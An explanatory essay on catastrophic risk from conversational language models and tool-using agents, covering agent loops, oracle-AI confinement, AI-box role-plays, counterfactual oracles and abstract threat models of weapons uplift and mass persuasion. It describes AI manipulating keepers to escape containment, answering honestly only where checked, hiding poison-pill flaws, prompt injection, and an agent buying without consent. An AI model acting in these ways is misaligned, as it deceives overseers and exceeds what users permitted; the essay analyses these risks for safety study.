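# Catastrophic risk from language models that only converse, and how it changes when they can act through tools

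## What a text-only model can do, and what tools add

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies train these programs on very large collections of writing and use them to build products, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, that answer questions, draft letters and write software. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than a hundred experts.

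Some researchers, developers and governments think that language models could contribute to a catastrophe. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, uses the definition of "global catastrophic risk" in United States law, which covers only events that could significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide. A model that only writes text can contribute to such an event only if people read the text and act on it. If its output also operates other software, it can contribute in other ways too.

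A text-only model's only output is text shown to a person, whereas an agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, executes it through software and takes in the result. Text-only models are also called "conversational models" or "chatbots", though newspapers use "chatbot" more loosely.

### How a model produces text

The model takes in a stretch of text and computes, for each token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one), the probability that this token comes next. A small routine draws one token from that distribution and appends it, and the model computes again on the lengthened text. If c is everything that stood before an answer and x₁ to xₙ are the answer's tokens, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

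p(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = p(x₁ | c) · p(x₂ | c, x₁) · … · p(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The probabilities depend on c and on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while people use the model. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes language models as memory-less functions, meaning that they keep nothing between runs. A model can seem to remember a conversation because the surrounding software feeds the earlier text back in each time. Models that "reason" are memory-less too. They produce intermediate steps first, and those steps become part of the text from which they generate the answer.

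This procedure directly affects only the computers that run it. A recipe, whether for bread or a nerve agent, is just text on a server until somebody reads it, believes it, has the means to follow it, and does so. Persuasion takes fewer steps, since reading can change a person's mind without any decision to follow instructions, but that person must still act to affect the rest of the world.

The person reading a text-only model's output can therefore stop a harmful plan as well as carry it out. Tomas Ward, a professor of data analytics, gives an example in The Journal's *What is an AI 'agent', how can it 'go rogue'*: somebody tells a very powerful AI to cut carbon emissions by 60 percent within a year, and it develops a computer virus that stops airports, trains and cars. A text-only model would only write this plan out, and most readers would not act on it. But this safeguard depends on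 how carefully the user reads. If a user pastes every reply unread into a command window, the model's output reaches the machine unchecked, only more slowly than it would through tools.

### One booking, step by step

A tool call removes the person from that position. The model outputs a request, such as to search the web, run a command or make a payment, and a separate program executes it and returns the result to the model. Posit's software documentation, *How it works*, warns programmers against the natural mistake of thinking that the model runs the tool itself. Van Duijn and colleagues call the separate program the harness, while Bengio and colleagues use "scaffolding" for the tools together with the code that connects them to the model.

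Suppose Maria asks an agent to get her from Vienna to Munich on Friday, before six and for less than 80 euros. The harness puts her request into a prompt with a list of tools. The list gives each tool's name, description and parameter schema, as Aalto University's *Tools, Agents, and Workflow Automation* explains. Maria's agent has tools to search timetables, reserve seats and pay with a stored card.

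The model continues this text as it continues any other, but training has made it likely to write a request in a particular format here, giving the name of the timetable search, the two cities and the date. At this point the model has only written text. The harness recognises the format, checks that the tool exists, the date is valid and Maria's account allows the request, and sends a query to the railway's computer. The computer returns four trains with their times and prices, and the harness appends them to the earlier text.

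The model runs again on the longer text and outputs a request to reserve a seat on the 12:30 train, which arrives in time and costs 69 euros. That train is full, so the harness appends the error message, and the model then requests a seat on the 13:30 instead. Next it calls the payment tool, which is the first step that Maria cannot undo by closing the window. Once the ticket is issued, the model outputs an ordinary sentence telling Maria that she leaves at 13:30. The cycle ends there because that output contains no tool call.

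The model only produced text, but that text went to software that makes a payment when it receives a well-formed request for one. The cycle also corrects mistakes that would remain if the model only gave advice. A text-only model might have recommended the full train, and Maria would have found out at the counter. The cycle also gives strangers a new way to influence the model, because the railway's page and Maria's instruction reach it in one stream of text. If someone has hidden instructions in that page, the model may follow them as if Maria had given them. This kind of attack is called prompt injection.

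Whoever builds the harness decides whether it stops to show Maria the price before paying or goes ahead. Developers can also try to train the model to ask first, but this is weaker than a confirmation that the harness enforces, which doesn't depend on the model's output. OpenAI trained its agent Operator to seek consent before irreversible actions such as purchases, but Stix and colleagues cite a case in which it bought something anyway, for a user who had told it only to find the cheapest option.

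### Aim, ability and surroundings

Serious harm from a chatbot or an agent generally requires three things at once: an aim whose pursuit does harm, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that permit the action. Bengio and colleagues similarly explain loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, by a system's capabilities, its propensity to use them against human intentions, and the environment in which it is deployed. The European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025) also has separate lists for capabilities, for propensities, and for affordances and context. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models.

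Harm can come from misuse, where a person intends it and a model helps bring it about, or from misalignment, where a model pursues something its developers and users did not intend. Misalignment does not require a model to want anything in the human sense, since a stable tendency in its output is enough. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways training can produce misalignment. First, the goal that developers specify may be a poor stand-in for the goal they have in mind. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but did not make them right more often. Second, the model may draw the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent went past it to the old spot.

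Simple errors fit the scheme less well. Stix and colleagues distinguish "pure malfunctions" from misalignment, and a malfunction can cause harm even when the aim is innocent and only the execution is at fault.

Misalignment without the other two conditions can look alarming but do little harm. Bengio and colleagues mention an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, hack and ruin him. Nobody intended this output, so the model was misaligned in their sense, but the message by itself did not hack anyone.

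Ability is harder to assign when a person does the work. A would-be poisoner who consults a chatbot has the chatbot's knowledge and his own hands, and what matters is how much further the two get together than he would get alone. Uplift is the name for this gain: the improvement in a person's success at a task from using a model, compared with a control group, usually one with internet access only. In the simplest case it is a difference between two rates,

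uplift = P(success with model and internet) − P(success with internet only).

If 30 of 100 people succeed with the model and 20 of 100 without it, the uplift is ten percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. The choice of control group matters because a model that repeats what a search engine finds in a minute may look impressive but give no uplift over people who can search the web. Uplift is not a suitable measure for an agent that does the whole task, since there is no human performance to compare, so testers count the agent's own successes instead.

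A system's surroundings consist largely of affordances, the actions they make available to it whatever its abilities. Stix and colleagues add permissions, the authorisations to use an affordance. For example, a system may be able to read posts on a social media site but lack permission to publish there, or it may have permission to publish but no connection to the site. A text-only model has very few affordances beyond producing text for a reader.

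Tools change more than this third condition, because a system's surroundings also affect how near it comes to the limit of its abilities, as Maria's full train showed on a small scale. The *Code of Practice* therefore counts tools twice, as a capability (the skill of using them) and as an affordance (access to them). Ability can also change the surroundings. Stix and colleagues warn that advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more access. A high score on a test of ability is thus evidence about only one of the three conditions, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, criticizes many evaluations for reporting performance without linking it to loss of control.

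A threat model fills in the conditions for a particular case. It states who or what causes the harm, by which steps, and under which conditions. "Chatbots might help terrorists" is not a threat model. One would have to say which people, what they already know, where they would fail without help, and what the model supplies at that point; with the steps in a row, one can try to put a probability on each. (The *Code of Practice* prefers "risk modelling", since "threat modelling" has a narrower meaning in computer security.)

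### Grades of access

Between a chat window and a robot arm lie several intermediate arrangements, and they differ in what they leave for a person to do.

| Grade | What the model's output can bring about | What a person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Words on a screen | Everything: check the words, find money and materials, contact others, act |
| Reading the web | Searches, and pages fetched for the model to work from | Everything except looking things up |
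| Running code | Programs that run, fail and run again after correction, usually in a sandbox (a closed computing environment) | Supply data, and carry the results out of the sandbox |
| Writing to accounts and services | Emails, posts, purchases, changes to files and records | Hand over the accounts, approve actions where the harness requires it, do all physical work |
| Long unattended work | Any of the above, for hours or days | Set the goal and pay the bill; look at the outcome, perhaps |
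| Control of physical equipment | Movements of robots, laboratory machines, vehicles or valves | Install, supply and repair the machines, and do what they cannot |

The order is rough. Reading the web is less passive than it sounds, because every page request also sends data out, and what comes back may contain a prompt injection. OpenAI's WebGPT, an early experiment with a text browser, did little more than read the web. Running code is a modest grade inside a well-sealed sandbox, but with an internet connection, a program can do much of what the next row describes. Long unattended work adds no tool, but it removes the person who might have checked between steps.

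An agent can also cause physical harm without the capabilities in the table's last row. If it can send messages and make payments, it can hire someone to act for it. A human intermediary is then involved again, as with a chat-only model, but this contractor may see only one piece of the job. Risk also depends on where a system is deployed. Stix and colleagues contrast two military systems, one that scans and transliterates archival documents and one in active use for targeting. The same malfunction would have very different consequences in each.

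### The same weights, with and without tools

"No tools" describes how a model is deployed, not the model itself. Bengio and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, which is a model, from ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. The *Code of Practice* likewise allows for many versions of one model, some with access to different tools. A product's name is therefore a poor guide to whether its model has tools. The Journal contrasts agents with chatbots such as ChatGPT, and it is right that a chatbot typically waits for a question while an agent works towards a goal. But ChatGPT with web search is using a tool, so it no longer belongs in the first row of the table.

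The developer can attach tools to a model at any time without changing its weights. Business customers who reach the model through a programming interface can often do so too, since the harness that connects the model to tools is ordinary code and may run on their own machines. With an open-weight model, whose weights are available for download, anyone with enough computing power can do it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Tests are therefore needed to show how far a finding that a model is harmless in a chat window applies to the same model with tools.

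The model limits how much tools can add. A model with little training in the format of tool calls will use tools badly, and a weak model remains weak even in an elaborate harness. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a governance framework from inside a large enterprise, grades agents by capability and treats tool calling as a marked step up. The company then decides separately how much autonomy to allow, using the capability grade as one input.

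### Tool access, autonomy and scale

Products tend to gain tools, independence and large numbers of users at about the same time, so comparing an old chatbot with a new agent does not separate the effects of these changes. For instance, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) compares ChatGPT 3.5 without tools to Claude Sonnet 3.5 with tools on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. This is a useful description of the two systems, but it cannot show what the tools contributed, because the models differ too.

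Autonomy is the extent to which a system works without its user's involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) separates it from tool access by keeping the model, tools, environment and user's request the same while changing the user's role over five levels. Maria's agent, for example, is more autonomous if it can pay without confirmation, even though its tools are the same. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which measure how well an agent performs rather than how much it leaves to the user.

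Scale is the number of copies and the speed at which they run, and the *Code of Practice* lists it apart from both tool access and human oversight. A rough sum shows why the three belong apart. Let N be the number of actions, p the share of them that would do harm, c the share of those that a person catches in time, and h the average harm of one that gets through. The expected harm is

N · p · (1 − c) · h.

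Tool access mostly raises h, because it widens what an action can do. Autonomy lowers c, and scale raises N. If Maria's agent gets the date wrong once in a thousand bookings, it makes 100 mistakes in 100,000 bookings. If travellers have to confirm each booking and notice nine in ten of the mistakes, ten wrong tickets remain, compared with 100 if there is no confirmation step. If the agent were connected to a hospital's appointment book, each mistake would do more harm.

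The calculation gives only an average, so it understates the risk of many failures at once. Copies of a model share their weights, so a page that misleads one copy may mislead most of them at around the same time. The calculation also applies to text-only models. For them, c is the share of harmful answers that readers disregard, h depends on what the remaining readers do, and N can reach many millions a day.

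## The older theory: would an AI that only answers questions be safe?

Years before ChatGPT was released, researchers were debating the safety of an "oracle", a hypothetical, highly capable AI confined to answering questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed the idea in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), and *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter draft from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, covers much of the same ground. The Oxford researchers asked how dangerous a machine more intelligent than people would be if it could only exchange text messages with its keepers. They took no position on how likely such machines are.

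### What confinement leaves open

Confinement is good at blocking physical escape routes. The builders can give the oracle no moving parts, put it in a cage that blocks radio signals, bury the cage in a concrete bunker and give someone the means to blow it all up. The Oxford researchers prefer simple barriers to sophisticated ones, because an oracle might hack an advanced electronic lock but could not break through a wall.

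An oracle that sought power could still use its answers to manipulate the people who control it, for instance by promising a world without poverty or disease, or by exploiting rivalries inside the institution that owns it. It could also supply a brilliant technology with a harmful flaw that nobody can detect, which the researchers call a "poison pill". Even a perfectly honest oracle could make society so dependent on its answers that nobody would dare to switch it off.

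The Oxford researchers argue that an oracle is worth confining even if it can talk its way out, because a sound physical box leaves persuasion as its only way out. They prefer this imperfect precaution to trying to stop general AI, since the world is unlikely to give up AI research. They add that a safe oracle is easier to specify than a safe AI that acts. Libertarians, communists and Kantians would each want different values in a machine that runs things, but they could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. However, "accurately" leaves a lot open, which weakens this argument. Two accurate answers can push a reader in opposite directions if one of them leaves out a drawback.

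Their other measures supplement the box. The keepers can restrict the oracle's answers to "yes", "no" and "undetermined", which slows any attempt at persuasion, and reset it after each run, which prevents some long-term plans. They can put the same question to several oracles that cannot communicate, so that a lie succeeds only if all of them happen to tell the same one. They can also check a random sample of answers, if people could solve the questions given time. They must choose the sample after the oracle has answered, because an oracle that could guess which answers they would check might be honest only in those.

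The Oxford researchers suggest checking a thousand answers, say, to get a good estimate of the oracle's trustworthiness. If a share f of all answers is false, the chance that n random checks find none of them is

(1 − f)ⁿ.

If one answer in a hundred is false, the chance that a thousand random checks find no false answers is about 0.00004. If one in ten thousand is false, the chance is about 0.9. Random checks are therefore a good way to test whether an AI is generally honest, but they would probably miss a rare, dangerous false answer.

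### The AI-box role-plays

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, tried to show that someone determined to keep an AI contained could be talked into releasing it. In 2002 he played the AI in two games over private text chat against a gatekeeper, who alone could let the AI out. The gatekeeper would receive $10 in the first game and $20 in the second if he refused until the end. Under the rules Yudkowsky wrote up afterwards, the players talk for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats, and a release obtained by a trick does not count. Both players keep the conversation secret and publish only the result.

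*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* reports that Yudkowsky, playing an AI, persuaded a human gatekeeper to release him in three of five games. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky says he won the first three and lost the last two. The later gatekeepers had offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them, and he thought they were more curious than convinced that no AI could do it.

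These games are weak evidence, and Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence." There were only five games, the same person played the AI in each, and the gatekeepers were not chosen at random but had sought out an argument about AI containment. A gatekeeper who gave in released nothing dangerous and lost only some money and perhaps some pride. Because the transcripts are secret, nobody can tell whether the winning arguments would work on a trained guard or relied on the game itself. Yudkowsky wanted to stop critics from saying that they would have resisted whatever he said, which is a fair debating move but leaves nothing to study.

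Later games have the same problem. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported further wins and found Yudkowsky's rules lacking in several ways. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is a defeated gatekeeper's account. Surprising games are more likely to get written up than games in which the gatekeeper simply kept refusing. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* puts the AI player's success rate at about half and doubts that a few hours of talk can do so much, since the world would then look different. Prisoners have years to work on their guards and rarely talk them into opening the gate. The games do count against inferring "nobody could persuade me" from "I cannot imagine being persuaded", but measuring persuasion requires controlled trials.

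### Two designs that assume the worst

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) avoid the question of how persuasive an oracle would be. They assume that at least one possible answer would lead to the oracle's release, that the oracle can find this answer, and that release brings it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would then always give that answer. They propose two designs that would remain safe and useful under these assumptions.

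The counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. A chance event E, called an erasure, happens with some small probability. If it happens, people never see the answer, and an automated system waits for the real outcome and scores the answer against it. If it does not happen, the oracle gets nothing and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote. Let F be the quantity they asked about, such as a share price in three months, and o the oracle's answer. With I = 1 if there is an erasure and I = 0 otherwise, the reward can be

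R = −I · (F − o)².

Squared error is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an oracle gets the best expected score by giving its honest expectation. Here the score counts only after an erasure, so the best answer is

o = E(F | E),

the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. (The E before the bracket stands for expectation.) Manipulation gains the oracle nothing. If people read the answer, its reward is already fixed at zero, and if the reward depends on the answer, there is no reader to manipulate. The oracle must not be able to tell in advance which case it is in, or it would have no reason to be accurate in the answers that people see.

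This design works only for a narrow range of questions. People must be able to score the answer automatically, by a method that the oracle cannot influence. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if people test the treatment after erasing the answer. They also must not ask a second oracle the same question after erasing the first one's answer. If the first oracle can predict that they will, its forecast may describe a world in which they have read the second oracle's answer.

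The low-bandwidth oracle chooses from a list L of answers that its builders consider safe. Suppose they ask which company's shares will do best next week, and L is a list of companies. If r(o) is the eventual rank of the company it picks, the reward is

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the length of the list, so the best choice earns 1 and the worst earns 0. This formula does not remove the oracle's incentive to escape. It would still choose an answer that led to its release if the list contained one, and safety depends on the builders having left all such answers out.

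The reward must also cover only the next answer, because a series of individually harmless answers could add up to a harmful message. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe builders who trust messages of up to five bits (32 possible answers) but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. The builders could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. But two safe messages may not be safe together, so the builders would have to check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

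### Predictions that make themselves true

The low-bandwidth oracle's answers create a problem even if nobody lies, because people read them. When the oracle predicts that a company's shares will rise, investors may buy them and push up the price, so the prediction helps to cause the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend asking questions whose best answer does not change when it is published.

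They illustrated the problem with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, a company made its normal profit a. If the prediction p was public, investors and customers reacted to it, and the profit became

0.7a + 0.6p.

The network learned only from cases in which its prediction was erased unread. Its error fell to zero on those predictions but not on published ones. It correctly learned to predict a profit of 6 for a company that would normally make 6, but publishing that prediction raised the profit to 7.8.

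If the researchers had instead rewarded accuracy on published predictions, the prediction that comes true would satisfy p = 0.7a + 0.6p, which gives p = 1.75a, or 10.5 for the same company. A network that predicted 10.5 would be exactly right, but its prediction would also have raised the profit from 6 to 10.5. The counterfactual oracle avoids this influence, but it predicts what would happen if nobody consulted it, which may differ from what happens once its users do.

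### Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought that people in this debate were wrong to picture AI as an agent locked in a box, since most software has no aim that would lead it to try to escape. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. Nothing in the program would lead it to trick a user who dislikes that route into taking it.

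Karnofsky called such a system a tool, a term unrelated to the tool calls of current language models. In his sense, tools and agents both start by calculating, from a fixed set of data, which action would maximize some measure. An agent then takes that action, while a tool explains the calculation to the user, including the action's likely effects and the alternatives. If a tool needs more data, it can recommend collecting it, but a person decides whether to do so. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work this way by default, because most software already did.

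Yudkowsky replied that "just make suggestions" is simple only when stated in English. A chess computer's full reason for a move may be a search through billions of positions, and a person cannot check by hand whether a proposed DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer. So the program must select what to show, using some criterion its designers give it. If the criterion is what the user will believe or do after reading, the program is choosing text for its effect on the user's mind, which is hard to distinguish from manipulation. In an example he adapted from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, reads that he will certainly die soon, and kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

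Much depends on how well the user can check the answer, so Karnofsky's case is strong for driving directions and much weaker for a protein. Even with directions, advice isn't clearly separate from action, as the pseudonymous essayist Gwern points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. So many drivers follow the program's advice that they change the traffic it is predicting, sometimes for the worse.

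Gwern's main argument is economic. People want a task done more than they want good advice on how to do it, and a person who must approve every step slows the machine down. If that person takes up a share h of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast, so a trader who accounts for half the delay in a trading system limits it to twice its present speed. The person may also stop contributing anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves, but by around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games. Readers of *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of the tool AI argument, argued more simply that anyone with the technology for a powerful tool also has most of what they need to build an agent.

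Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to gather and how long to compute will learn more efficiently. An agent can always refrain from acting, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool. But this comparison ignores harm, and a buyer might reasonably accept a slower system that cannot empty a bank account. Gwern grants that regulation and the fear of rare disasters can slow the move to agents. Still, companies later connected their language models to search engines, payment systems and command lines, which fits his prediction better than Karnofsky's default.

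### Scientist AI

The case for systems that do not act has since returned in a more technical form. Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would have two parts, a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Both would keep track of their uncertainty. In outline, the system would weigh each theory by how well the data support it:

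p(answer | question, data) = Σ p(answer | question, theory) · p(theory | data),

where the sum runs over the theories. A system that relied on one confident theory might overlook a danger that a rival theory predicts, and this average is meant to prevent that. Bengio and his colleagues would use the system for scientific research and as a guardrail for agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that a proposed action does harm, and other software would block the action if the estimate was too high.

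This answers part of Yudkowsky's objection, because the training target is a probability that doesn't depend on the reader's reaction. But nobody can sum over all possible theories, so a real system would approximate, and its errors might be largest in the unfamiliar situations where a guardrail matters most. Accurate answers about a pathogen would also help poisoners as much as doctors. And anyone could turn the system into an agent by building a simple harness that asks it which action would best achieve a goal. Gwern's economic argument applies here too, since customers who want the work done have a reason to build such a harness.

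### From oracles to chatbots

The oracle literature mostly assumes a machine with a goal that persists from one answer to the next. The machine would need such a goal to plan an escape, plant poison pills deliberately, or be honest only on the questions that people check. A language model without memory could carry a plan through many conversations only if it had stored notes, or if its weights gave it a tendency to behave the same way each time. But it can write as a character with goals. Gwern had thought the idea that a system trained only to predict could behave like an agent was mostly theoretical, until he saw how well GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, imitated one.

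The reward rules of the two oracle designs also help to compare ways of training language models. When a model learns to predict existing text, its prediction cannot change the words it is scored against, much as an erased answer cannot change the outcome. When developers train a model on human ratings, a person reads the answer first and the reward depends on that person's reaction, which the counterfactual oracle was designed to avoid. Such training can reward persuasion even if the model has no plan to escape. Armstrong and O'Rourke saw something similar in news programs that feed people stories confirming their opinions, and called these programs very weak manipulative oracles.

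Several of the older dangers, like misuse, do not require the model to have a goal. A model that suggests faulty code by mistake can do the same damage as one that hides the fault on purpose. A forecast can come true because enough people believe it, and people can come to depend on a model simply because it is convenient.

Chatbots differ from the theory most obviously in who receives the answers. In the theory, an oracle has a few keepers who know that it may be dangerous and can restrict its answers to a few bits. A chatbot with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can convey more than 16 bits with a single token, and it has hundreds of millions of users, most of whom only want help with something like a letter or a recipe. If 700 million people each received a harmful suggestion and one in a million acted on it, 700 people would act on it. Asking the same chatbot twice also doesn't give users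 the protection of several independent oracles, because its copies are likely to repeat the same error.

In other respects, having many users makes the older scenario less likely. No ordinary user can release the model or give it a laboratory, so persuading one of them achieves far less than persuading the keeper of the only oracle. Users also compare answers with each other, which an oracle's keeper might be unable to do, so a manipulative answer that appeared in millions of conversations would soon be reported in the press.

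## How text alone could lead to catastrophe, and what each argument assumes

Five arguments describe how a text-only model could lead to a catastrophe, and each depends on several premises. The harm can start with a single user who intends it or with many users who don't. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step in such an argument needs its own evidence. For example, showing that AI could cause severe disruption does not show that the disruption would spread worldwide or that people could not recover from it.

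### Help with a weapon or a cyberattack

1. Some people want to kill on a large scale, or to disable systems on which many lives depend, but do not know how.
2. A model tells them what they need to know, in a form they can use.
3. They can get the materials and do the remaining work.
4. Enough of them try that somebody succeeds, and nobody contains the damage.

Therefore the model makes a catastrophe more likely.

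According to *Dark Speculation* (2025), Karnofsky has argued that hardly anybody both knows how to make a biological weapon and wants to use one, but that AI could give the people who want to use one the skills to make it.

Critics reply that lack of information is not the main obstacle, because much of it is already in libraries and online, and knowing how to make something is different from making it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), describes a drug-discovery model whose objective researchers reversed, so that it searched for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within hours it had listed tens of thousands of candidates, but somebody would still have had to make one. The review concludes that AI helps mainly with digital tasks, and that physical work and tacit knowledge (skill that people learn by practice and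 find hard to write down) remain substantial barriers. It also cites an analysis that considers these barriers overstated.

The objection is weaker for a user who already has some training. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. The objection is weaker still for cyberattacks, where the text a model writes can itself be the working tool. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a proposal for common limits across AI companies, similarly says that a language model helps most with the stages of a biological attack that are hard mainly for lack of information, and less with those that are hard mainly because they require materials or laboratory skill.

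### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a harmful project has four steps: finding a workable method, preparing the means, gaining access to the target, and causing the harm before anyone intervenes. If failure at any step ends the project, the chance of success is

P = p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄,

where each p is the chance of passing that step for someone who has passed the earlier ones. With N attempts, the expected number of successes is N · P. All the figures in this table are invented.

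| | Method | Preparation | Access | Execution | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Advice from a chatbot | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.018 |
| An agent that also helps with access | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.072 |

The advice makes success 3.6 times as likely, and the agent increases that likelihood by another factor of four. The last row is possible only if access can be gained digitally, as with a computer network. An agent that can only work online is much less help in getting into a locked building.

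Perfect advice on the first two steps would raise both probabilities to 1, but the product would still be 0.05. In this example, a flawless adviser is less dangerous than a mediocre agent because the adviser cannot help with the step where most attempts fail.

The number of attempts matters as much as the chance of success. The chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − P)ᴺ,

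so with ten attempts it is about 5 percent without a model, 17 percent with the chatbot and 53 percent with the agent. A model can also raise N, by encouraging people who would otherwise never have started. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns that if attacks become fully autonomous, their number may depend on what the AI can do instead of on how many attackers there are.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to replace invented figures with estimates. For each of nine kinds of cyberattack, they calculated the expected yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. Nine security experts estimated how AI would change these factors for one kind, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight, a language model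 made the estimates while playing five different experts. The estimates implied that the best AI of the time raised the expected damage in seven of the nine cases, and no single factor explained the increase in all seven.

These results are better evidence of where experts disagree than of how large the risk is. In the one case that both groups estimated, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts'. Murray and colleagues also assumed that attackers could get around a model's safeguards, left out improvements in defence, and advised against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

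The number of steps in an attack affects who is likely to succeed. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled biological attacks by a few powerful actors and many weak ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 amateurs each pass any given step with probability 0.1, and ten state programmes with probability 0.8. If there are five steps, the amateurs can expect 0.1 successes in total and the states 3.3. If there are only two, the amateurs can expect 100 and the states 6.4. In the paper's model too, the likely perpetrator is powerful when there are many steps, but weaker actors quickly overtake as the number of steps falls.

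A model could also have this effect by making steps easier without removing any. If it doubled the amateurs' chance of success at each of five steps to 0.2, they could expect 3.2 successes, about as many as the states. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) applies this reasoning to ESM3, a model that designs proteins and does not converse, and judges that it could make four of seven steps easier. The paper acknowledges that this judgement is subjective, and a step that becomes slightly easier may still stop almost everyone.

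### When the steps are correlated

The product is exact only if each probability is conditional on success at all the earlier steps. Suppose instead that researchers test each step separately on the whole group of would-be attackers and find pass rates of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5. Multiplying these gives 0.005 again, but that is right only if passing some steps doesn't change the chance of passing the others. Somebody who is good at one technical task is often good at others. In the extreme case, the one in ten who pass the hardest step also pass all the rest, and the true figure is 0.1, twenty times as high.

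Correlation also changes how much the model raises the chance of success. In this extreme case, chatbot advice that raises the first two rates to 0.9 and 0.4 leaves the total unchanged, because the same tenth of the group still gets through. The chatbot's factor therefore falls from 3.6 to 1. An agent that also raises the third rate to 0.4 quadruples the total to 0.4, provided that the same people still pass every step.

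Another error can arise even when the original figures are properly conditional, because advice changes who reaches the later steps. In the table's first row, 100 of 1,000 people reach the access step, ten pass it and five succeed. With advice, 360 reach it, but the extra 260 needed help to get that far and may be less able. If only 2 percent of them pass, about 15 people pass in total and between seven and eight succeed. The chance of success is then about 0.008, instead of the 0.018 that results from assuming 10 percent of all 360 pass.

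*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* accounts for shared skill by making each probability conditional on all earlier steps and on the type of attacker. Murray and colleagues asked their experts for the chance of success at each step given success at the one before. Conditioning on the previous step alone is enough only if nobody can reach a step without passing all the earlier ones, and they acknowledge that real attacks repeat steps and take them in different orders.

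### Persuading very many people

1. Very many people ask a model about politics, health or the intentions of other groups.
2. Its answers shift their beliefs in the same direction.
3. The new beliefs change what they do.
4. Together, their actions cause a disaster such as a war or a lasting dictatorship, before anyone corrects the beliefs.

Therefore a model can contribute to a catastrophe without telling anyone how to build anything.

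*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes a version of this argument, warning that AI could give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour and make it harder for people to organise resistance. A chatbot would not need exceptional skill to affect politics. If it changed the votes of one in 200 people in an electorate of 100 million, those 500,000 votes could decide a close election.

But changing the result of a close election would not be a catastrophe, and the evidence that models shift opinion even that much is contested. Measured effects are often small, and an opinion reported after a conversation may fade before it affects behavior. People also hear from friends, newspapers and rival chatbots, so campaigns in opposite directions may partly cancel out. They would cancel less if most people used the same model, because any slant in its answers would push all of them the same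 way. The slant could come from a government's orders or from an accident of training. Even so, the last premise is the hardest to support, because it requires a large group to act on a false belief while opponents, courts and journalists fail to stop them.

### Directing people

1. A model, or somebody using it, has a harmful plan.
2. The plan continues from one conversation to the next.
3. People carry out the parts that text cannot.
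4. They do not see the purpose, or do not mind it, and nobody stops them.

Therefore a model without hands could still cause physical harm on a large scale.

Each of Yudkowsky's role-plays involved persuading only one guard. A large plan needs many more people, any of whom may refuse, make mistakes or go to the police. If it requires thirty people, and each has a 90 percent chance of doing the job properly and keeping quiet, the chance that all thirty do is about 4 percent.

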